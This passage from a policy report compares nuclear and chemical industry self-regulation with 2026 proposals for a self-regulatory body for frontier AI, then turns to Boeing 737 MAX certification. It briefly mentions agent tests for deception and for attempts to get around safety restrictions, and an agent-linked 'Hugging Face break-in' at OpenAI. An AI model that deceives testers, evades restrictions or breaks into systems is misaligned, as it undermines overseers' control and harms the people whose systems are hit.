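American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years before 2010. Claims Journal reported that utility officials gave INPO much of the credit. Rees judged self-regulation in the nuclear industry a success. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

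Every nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their work on Responsible Care, note that this is a common problem in industries with few firms. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less, but an owner can also increase running time by putting off a shutdown, as the owner of Davis-Besse did.

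The NRC might have produced much of the improvement without INPO. It tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and by 2009 most plants had the equivalent of at least three full-time inspectors.

The NRC's inspectors did not get everything fixed, though. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against lax government oversight, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least one plant had still not made. At least 62 plants were affected, and the NRC had declared some of the issues "resolved" as early as 1978. This is evidence against giving the NRC all the credit, but it also reflects poorly on INPO, whose members were the companies that had not made the improvements.

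### Responsible Care before outside certification

Responsible Care left a much better statistical record, because most chemical companies never joined and the government published their emissions.

The programme began in the late 1980s as an attempt to rescue the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries that the public thinks are unsafe or unable to control themselves.

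Every member of the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes mostly covered how companies organised their work rather than the results they had to achieve. For example, members had to make "ongoing" reductions in waste, but each company decided how large the reductions would be. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

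King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and came from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions to the government. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. Then, for each plant, they estimated how much a plant of that size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

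Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their branch, or if their branch polluted more than others. After 1990, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, though the gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. From 1990, non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before, while members sped up by only about 2 points.

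This does not establish that membership slowed the reduction of pollution, and it is safer to conclude that membership did not visibly speed it up. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, for instance. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect.

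Companies choose whether to join, and this could mislead a simple comparison in either direction. The programme would look bad if it attracted companies that found pollution hard to cut, and good if it attracted those that were going to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that affected whether a company joined but not how much the plant in question polluted. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, say, might make Dow keener to join without changing anything at its plant in Louisiana. (The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana.)

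They found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, membership cancelled out nearly four years of reductions. An early version of their paper had found no difference in most tests and increases of 7–9% in the rest, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful, but neither version found that members polluted less.

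Membership might increase pollution by reducing the pressure on dirty companies. King and Lenox suggest that the programme made companies look alike to outsiders, so a dirty company could join and then do less to cut its pollution.

The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied nearly 3,000 plants over the same period. In slides on this research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the accidents that companies must report to the workplace safety regulator as those that kill at least one person or put three in hospital. Using the same general method as in the pollution study, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with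 similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this much smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

So a programme without outside checks or serious penalties seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies already wanted fewer explosions, so shared advice about preventing them may have been enough.

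### After outside certification

In 2002 the association announced a new management system and outside verification of plant security. It cited both in response to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems every three years. The auditors visited headquarters and a selection of plants. They checked that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not set a limit on emissions.

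Two studies compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after this change, both using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expected outside audits to make self-regulation work.

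King himself viewed the reforms more favourably. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he praised the association for introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He also cited his 2005 research, which found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research came too early to measure the effect of the certification requirement, which began the same year, so the later studies are better evidence on certification.

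### Sanctions, shared fate and rival explanations

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. They contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which had twice shown its plant assessments to the NRC. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Peach Bottom supports the idea that self-regulation needs sanctions, because private criticism achieved little there until the government stopped the reactors. Davis-Besse shows the limits of sanctions, because nobody can punish a failure before someone notices it. The fall in chemical accidents suggests that sanctions aren't always necessary. The certification studies don't settle whether they are, because those studies concern audits rather than penalties. A proper test would compare a programme that expelled or fined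 offenders with a similar one that did not, and these two industries don't provide that comparison.

Shared fate explains less than it seems to, because chemical makers had it too. They set up Responsible Care because the public blamed all of them for Bhopal. But they mainly shared a bad reputation, which King and Lenox point out a trade association can repair through public relations without cleaning up a single plant. Nuclear operators also shared insurance costs and a regulator that could respond to one plant's accident with new demands on all the others, so it was harder for them to protect themselves by looking safe.

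The kind of company that joined Responsible Care explains some of the programme's poor results, but probably not all of them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that it had mainly attracted companies that found pollution harder to cut, which biased simple comparisons against it, but they still found no benefit after correcting for this. INPO avoided this selection problem because every operator joined.

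The two industries also differed in other ways. King and Lenox, citing Rees, note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less economic competition, and that the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". With only two programmes to compare, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered. The evidence for the NRC's role is the most direct, because the order of events at Peach Bottom is known.

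### The same conditions among AI developers

These conditions come from work on reactors and chemical plants that long predates frontier AI developers, so applying them to AI is an inference. The condition on the number of companies is the easiest to meet, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so an engineer who inspected another company's reactor did not usually work for a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. An engineer from one of them who spent two weeks examining another's training runs would learn valuable secrets, so the host would have good reason to hide information. Independent inspectors, like the three who examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, would reduce this problem, but they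 would know less about how a large developer works day to day.

What happens to one AI developer affects the others to some extent, and OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. INPO was set up to circulate this kind of warning routinely, including after near-accidents that never reach the news. But a scandal at one AI company could also send its customers to a rival, whereas households served by a local electricity monopoly could hardly switch.

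Frontier AI has no close equivalent of the NRC. Even after the US government's interventions in the summer of 2026, a frontier developer has no operating licence that an agency could suspend, and no government inspectors work permanently at its offices. If an AI version of INPO found that a company's performance was declining, as INPO did at Peach Bottom in 1984, and the company ignored it, it would have no such regulator to turn to.

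It would also be hard to tell whether such a body worked. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to publish such detailed figures every year. Outsiders have no comparable record of AI developers' security failures or of what their models did in testing. If an AI body also kept its inspection reports secret, the public would have to rely on the body's own account of its results.

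An association of competitors that punishes a member may be breaking antitrust law, as King notes in the article for the Tuck School of Business. FINRA largely avoids this problem because Congress authorised its disciplinary powers and the SEC supervises them. Frontier developers could start sharing safety lessons without a new law, but they would probably need one to fine or expel each other without antitrust risk.

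## The proposed self-regulatory body for frontier AI

In 2026 several people and companies proposed a "FINRA for AI", an industry-funded body that would write and enforce safety rules for frontier developers. The first proposals were for SROs supervised by government. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing a body with no government supervisor, and the White House and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement that created no regulator.

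### From the Frontier Model Forum to Google's plan

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its work includes coordinating how members manage risk. In April 2026 Thomas, the law student who admires FINRA's compulsory membership, called the Forum a "proto-SRO". Every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it, but it had no legal authority, could not compel developers to join and had no government supervisor.

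He wanted Congress to supply all of these. A new agency would recognise the Forum as the SRO for frontier AI, and every developer above certain thresholds would have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further safety tests before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

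Thomas's main argument is that competition gives each developer a reason to cut its testing, since one that tests for longer releases later and loses customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment on new models because it saw little sense in making promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of testing for longer. However, such a rule doesn't give companies a reason to make it strict, since they would all save money under a weak one. Thomas relies on the agency and the independent directors to prevent a weak rule.

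In June the large developers published their own plans. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) favoured strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, and making it the main federal institution for frontier safety. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) instead proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) and linked to Thomas's article. The industry would fund FARO, and a government agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, could veto its decisions. FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not specify which group would have the majority.

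Developers would become members of FARO once they had built a frontier model. Google suggested temporarily defining this as any model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (basic calculations). It wanted to replace this threshold quickly with a test of the model's abilities, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

FARO's initial requirements would be light. Each member would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check once a year that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the member would also attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. The auditor would work from a standard set of documents, and the company could correct problems before the report was final. Only FARO would receive the report. Independent auditors might later examine the models themselves, once FARO had adopted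 technical standards.

A company could pass the early audits by carefully following a weak framework. Responsible Care's certification, which covered procedures rather than emissions, had the same flaw. It is also unclear how binding Google meant the audits to be. Its paper compared FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

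### Hassabis's design

Demis Hassabis published a more ambitious version on 14 July. A month earlier, the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, and Anthropic had negotiated for two and a half weeks to restore them, with no established procedure for doing so. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had already been briefing the administration, rival developers and European officials for months, and he wanted the new body running by the end of the year.

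Hassabis proposed a standards body under federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. He told Axios that independent members should hold the majority and could include winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Industry and government would also have seats. He did not explain who would choose the independent members, which matters if they are supposed to outvote the companies.

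Industry would provide most of the body's funding. The body would need enough to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and treat any model that scored above a threshold as "Frontier-class". The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, and models below the threshold would be exempt. Benchmark scores are a better measure of danger than the amount of computation. But nobody can score a model before it exists, so a regulator could not use the scores to decide which training runs to watch. A regulator can use a computation threshold for this, at least roughly.

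The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to develop tests for hacking, biological threats and other dangerous abilities. Tests of agents could also check for deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. Hassabis wanted the assessments to encourage good practices too, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable to people.

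He suggested updating the tests about every three months at first. Developers would help design the tests for their own models until the body wrote its own "held-out" tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

Developers would start by voluntarily submitting models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before entering the US market. Developers would also work with the body to fix serious flaws found after release.

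Hassabis expected the compulsory stage to follow quickly, but he did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A private body cannot close the US market on its own, so the change would almost certainly need an act of Congress. That could take a long time, as it did in stockbroking, where Congress made NASD membership compulsory 44 years after the NASD registered.

Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary". This is the only power in his plan that clearly applies before a model is nearly ready for release. He didn't say who would order a slowdown, whether it would mean smaller training runs or longer gaps between them, or how anyone would check that companies had complied.

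A review before release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which ended the day before he published.

The plan also would not have stopped the government from repeating what it did to Anthropic. TechCentral pointed out that a standards body would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so officials could still block a model that had passed every test. Companies would get a more predictable procedure only as long as the administration chose to rely on it.

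### A 30-day review and a seven-week lead

Whether developers would submit to a review voluntarily depends partly on how much a month's delay would harm them. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. From 2024 to mid-2026, the median model that took the lead on this index kept it for 49 days. A 30-day delay is about 61% of that time.

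Suppose a developer has a new leading model ready on day 0, and a rival will overtake it on day 49. If only the first developer submits to review, it releases on day 30 and leads for 19 days instead of 49. A model whose lead would have lasted less than 30 days would never lead.

If the rival also waits 30 days, it releases on day 79 and the first developer keeps its 49-day lead. Customers get both models a month later, but neither company loses ground to the other. This supports Thomas's argument for compulsory membership. It also means that a careful developer would lose the most ground during the voluntary stage, when Hassabis needs developers to take part.

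The real cost would often be smaller. Thirty days is the maximum, and some of the review could happen while the developer finished its own testing. A company also doesn't lose all its customers when it loses the top place on an index.

A compulsory review could still affect competition if it took longer for some models than for others. A model cleared in 10 days would gain 20 days on a rival that needed the full 30. A model that failed and went through a second full review would wait 60 days, longer than the median lead. Every developer would therefore have a strong reason to try to influence the reviewers.

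### The Bessent plan and Thomas's second version

Within a week of Hassabis's essay, news emerged of a similar plan inside the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator, modelled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would help the AI companies set the standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were still undecided.

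The SEC has supervised SROs since the 1930s, but it has no expertise in biological weapons or hacking. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) preferred to build the supervisor around CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. He had wanted a new agency in April, but by July he thought a formally independent agency would offer little protection from politics, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president remove the heads of such agencies at will. Independence would have to come from the SRO's own board, which alone could remove its members.

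He also changed his mind about giving every company a seat. Members would instead elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. This should keep out people either group distrusts, but it would also let the industry governors block any independent candidate they consider too strict.

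Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The government's energy regulator can ask the electricity industry's SRO for a new standard, but Thomas notes that it can't impose consequences if the result is poor. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Thomas wanted the AI supervisor to be able to both request rules and rewrite them.

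Most earlier proposals contained little on enforcement. Thomas wanted examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, to audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass safety tests before deployment. This goes further than Hassabis's review, but it might still have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents and possibly before they would have counted as deployed.

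Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. He proposed funding the SRO through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. Users of foreign and open models running in the United States would then contribute too, and no single developer could threaten the SRO's income. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, and the SRO could require them to hold a licence to sign off on tests. Officers would risk losing their licence if they approved a bad test, but could take it to another company if they resigned in protest.

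Thomas accepted that Congress could give a government agency the same advantages but argued that it never has. Congress has in fact granted some of them to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The office is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. Thomas's argument is stronger on salaries, since no agency routinely pays its engineers $1 million.

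Thomas also expects developers to want the SRO to police their rivals. This incentive works when a violation gives one company an advantage over the others. It didn't help investors on Nasdaq in the early 1990s, because many dealers benefited from the same wide spreads.

### A standards body without the government

The government's version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the reporting.

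On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. These details come from anonymous sources, and the companies could change their plans.

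The Authority would set standards for outside testing before release, reporting safety incidents and accrediting auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. 李 reported that the people planning it disagreed about whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing frontier models need, but the planners had not settled how to divide the work.

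The group had discussed several well-known people for the Authority's leadership, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano knows the subject well, but his OpenAI role would make him a poor choice if the Authority wanted advisers with no ties to its members.

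It was also unclear what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. A private body can penalise its members if they agree to it by contract, as American stock exchanges did before the 1934 law. But a member that disliked a penalty could leave the Authority, and no government agency would take over the case. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry.

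### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

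Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other people's systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the monitoring would cover training as well as deployment, so in this respect the Accord goes further than Hassabis's review before release. But it does not appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law or regulation.

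CNA (2026) reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. By 31 December the companies were to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce the controls. They were to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then.

These dates make it easier to see whether the companies have kept their promises. However, a company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The company would also choose its own auditor, and neither the auditor nor the government could use the Accord to stop a training run or a release.

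The table compares the 2026 proposals with the main features of a supervised SRO.

| Proposal | Government supervisor | Membership | Power over a release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April and July | Yes, with the final say over rules and penalties | Compulsory for US frontier developers | Developers must pass tests first | Fines and suspension of models |
| Google's FARO, June | Yes, with a veto | Developers of frontier models | Developers attest to their own compliance; audits of models may follow | Not specified |
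| Hassabis, July | Yes, but he names no agency | Voluntary at first | None at first; later a required test | Exclusion from the US market once the test is compulsory |
| Bessent plan, July | The SEC | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Standards Authority, September | None | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord, September | No legal supervisor | Voluntary; six companies signed | None | None |

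### Private power under the Constitution

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objects that FINRA is unconstitutional, which would make it a bad model for AI regulation. Much of the legal dispute concerns the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress can't let a private body exercise government power unless a government agency keeps control over it.

Alpine Securities, the brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, has tested this limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington objected that an expulsion could take effect before the SEC had properly reviewed it, so a brokerage might be out of business by the time the SEC decided that FINRA had been wrong. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. Higher courts may disagree,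 but for now the main requirement is that the government reviews serious penalties before they do irreversible damage.

Courts have also objected when an agency had too little control over an SRO's rules. In 2022 an appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law that empowered horse racing's national self-regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the body's rules. Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks.

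To address these problems, Thomas's second version would have the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to act against developers directly. These powers should make the SRO easier to defend in court, but they could make it slower. The SEC took eight months to approve FINRA's Rule 4111, more than four times the median lead on Epoch's index. Minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, would need a faster procedure.

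The Alpine ruling would also complicate emergency suspensions. If a model began attacking other companies' systems, an SRO might need to suspend it within hours, and a full government review would take too long. Congress could authorize the supervisor to issue temporary suspensions itself, on the SRO's advice.

The board's independence is a harder problem. Thomas wants its members to be beyond the president's reach, but the more their decisions bind companies by law, the easier it is for a challenger to argue that they hold executive power and should answer to the president. The Cato Institute describes how federal agencies gradually took authority from the financial SROs they supervised, a process that commentators call "federalization". A federal agency could similarly take authority from the AI SRO if it performed badly, even without a court ruling.

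The Standards Authority would largely avoid these constitutional objections because it would exercise no government power. For the same reason, it would have less protection from antitrust law.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so frontier developers face less legal risk when they share safety lessons than when they fine a rival or refuse to accredit an auditor. A coordinated slowdown would be riskier still, because competitors would be agreeing to offer customers less.

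Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous.

In April, Thomas argued that a law could solve this for AI, as one had for brokerages. In July, he suggested a temporary alternative. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry to meet national needs, to sponsor a voluntary safety agreement exempt from antitrust liability. Developers could then write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that followed them.

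This would require the White House to sponsor the agreement, but the reported plan for the Standards Authority has no government involvement. Without sponsorship or a new law, the companies would probably stick to the safer work of writing standards and sharing warnings. The White House Accord would not protect them either, because a voluntary agreement with the president does not change antitrust law.

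### Smaller and open-model developers

FINRA has thousands of member firms, while an AI SRO might have a dozen. Each would have far more influence over the rules than almost any brokerage has over FINRA's. Smaller developers fear that the largest companies would use this influence to keep them out.

Thomas replied that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following safety rules would not be much of an extra barrier. This is convincing for start-ups that train their own frontier models, but less so for those that adapt someone else's open model, because they have not spent those billions and safety tests could be a large part of their costs.

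His second version deals with part of this problem. The supervisor would keep a register of open models that had passed its tests, and would pay for the first round of testing. A business could then use a registered model without repeating the tests if it declared that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Companies deploying open models would have no vote in the SRO, but the supervisor would write their rules, so their competitors could not regulate them directly.

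The reported plan for the Standards Authority offers less protection. 李 reported that its planners did not expect to assess Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. These developers could therefore face rules they had no part in writing. The Authority would also set the threshold for which models it covered.

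Thomas wanted the supervisor to set this threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. As another safeguard, the Washington Examiner article proposed that any compulsory AI SRO expire after five years unless it could show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest developers.

The same companies could also influence which dangers the body covers. Google's FARO would focus on hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leave issues such as children's use of chatbots to ordinary law. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objected that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A narrow remit is still reasonable for a technical body, provided other regulators have the powers and staff to deal with the rest.

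### Companies that do not join

Most of the industry's leaders welcomed Hassabis's proposal. Nadella and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported it, and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", although his company had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. But public support commits a company to little, and each company's position varied with the proposal. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new regulator but signed the voluntary Accord, which Nadella did not sign despite praising Hassabis's plan.

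Hassabis hoped that the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" would make companies want to join. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, was more sceptical. According to TechCentral, he argued that international financial standards had worked because ignoring them carried real penalties, and that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Responsible Care's record on pollution supports his view, but the programme did appear to reduce accidents, which companies already had their own reasons to prevent. AI developers have similar reasons to prevent thefts of their models, but weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

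Foreign developers would be harder to bring into the review. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with demands such as government approval of models. If Chinese developers stayed outside the review, they could gain on American companies, as the rival does in the 49-day example, even if every American developer took part.

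Thomas would exclude foreign companies from the SRO, because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests and because Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until it met the SRO's rules. This would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who could still find ways to reach a blocked service or download an open model. For the longer term, Google suggested that countries test their own companies' models and recognise each other's approvals. That would require the United States and China to trust each other's tests.

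## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators already rely on each other's approvals, as Google hopes AI regulators will. For decades, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved an airliner, most other countries accepted it after a limited review of their own. That trust weakened after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the design, but Boeing employees had done most of the checking.

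### From design to daily service

The FAA, a government regulator, makes several separate decisions about an aircraft. A type certificate approves the design. To get one, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA which standards apply and how it will show that the design meets them, and then spends years on analysis and tests. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. Once aircraft are in service, the FAA can order inspections or repairs through an airworthiness directive, or ground the whole fleet.

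| FAA decision | What it covers | Use on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Approval of the MAX 8 in March 2017 and the MAX 10 in October 2026 |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's production system | Monthly limit on production after January 2024 |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | FAA takeover of this task from Boeing in 2019 |
| Directive or grounding order | Aircraft in service | Grounding from March 2019 to November 2020 |

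A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate, which lets many of the unchanged parts stay under older standards. Boeing did this with the MAX, which descends from an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. This avoids re-examining parts with a long safety record, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to present a new feature as a small change to an old one.

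The FAA writes the standards under authority from Congress, after public comment. Companies influence the standards through advisory committees, and private engineering bodies such as RTCA and SAE International write many of the detailed methods that the FAA accepts for showing compliance.

Industry committees also advise on procedure. In 2012 an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee chaired a committee on reforming certification. The FAA followed the committee's recommendations by expanding the programme that lets manufacturers check their own work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Bahrami later worked for the aerospace industry's trade association and then returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety. Boeing had useful experience to offer the committee, but its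 employee was helping to decide how closely the FAA would oversee Boeing.

### How Boeing came to check its own designs

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It delegates because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner and because the manufacturer's staff know the product better. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

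At the start of a project, the FAA decides which tasks to keep and which to delegate. For a delegated task, Boeing's engineers produce the test results or analysis, and another Boeing employee, acting as the FAA's representative, decides whether they meet the standard. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating on what it considers riskiest, before it issues the type certificate.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each representative individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which came fully into force in 2009. The agency now authorised companies, and experienced companies could appoint and manage their own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Its managers and advisers passed information between the representatives and the FAA, partly to reduce how many questions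 reached the agency's engineers. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX concluded that this arrangement prevented representatives from raising concerns freely.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks (87%). In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Trivial and critical tasks have equal weight in these figures, so they don't measure how much of the important work the FAA kept.

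The FAA office that supervised Boeing had only 24 engineers, six of them senior, for all the company's airliners. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features and that the agency needed to be involved earlier. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but events soon supported their warning.

Boeing's representatives also had to judge the work of the company that paid them. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of them reported "undue pressure". The FAA already knew of the problem, and its settlement with Boeing a year earlier had barred the two most senior people in the company's certification unit from advocating for Boeing.

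### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher up, which could push the nose too high in some manoeuvres and made the pilot's controls feel less smooth than the rules required. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

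The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS could push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally.

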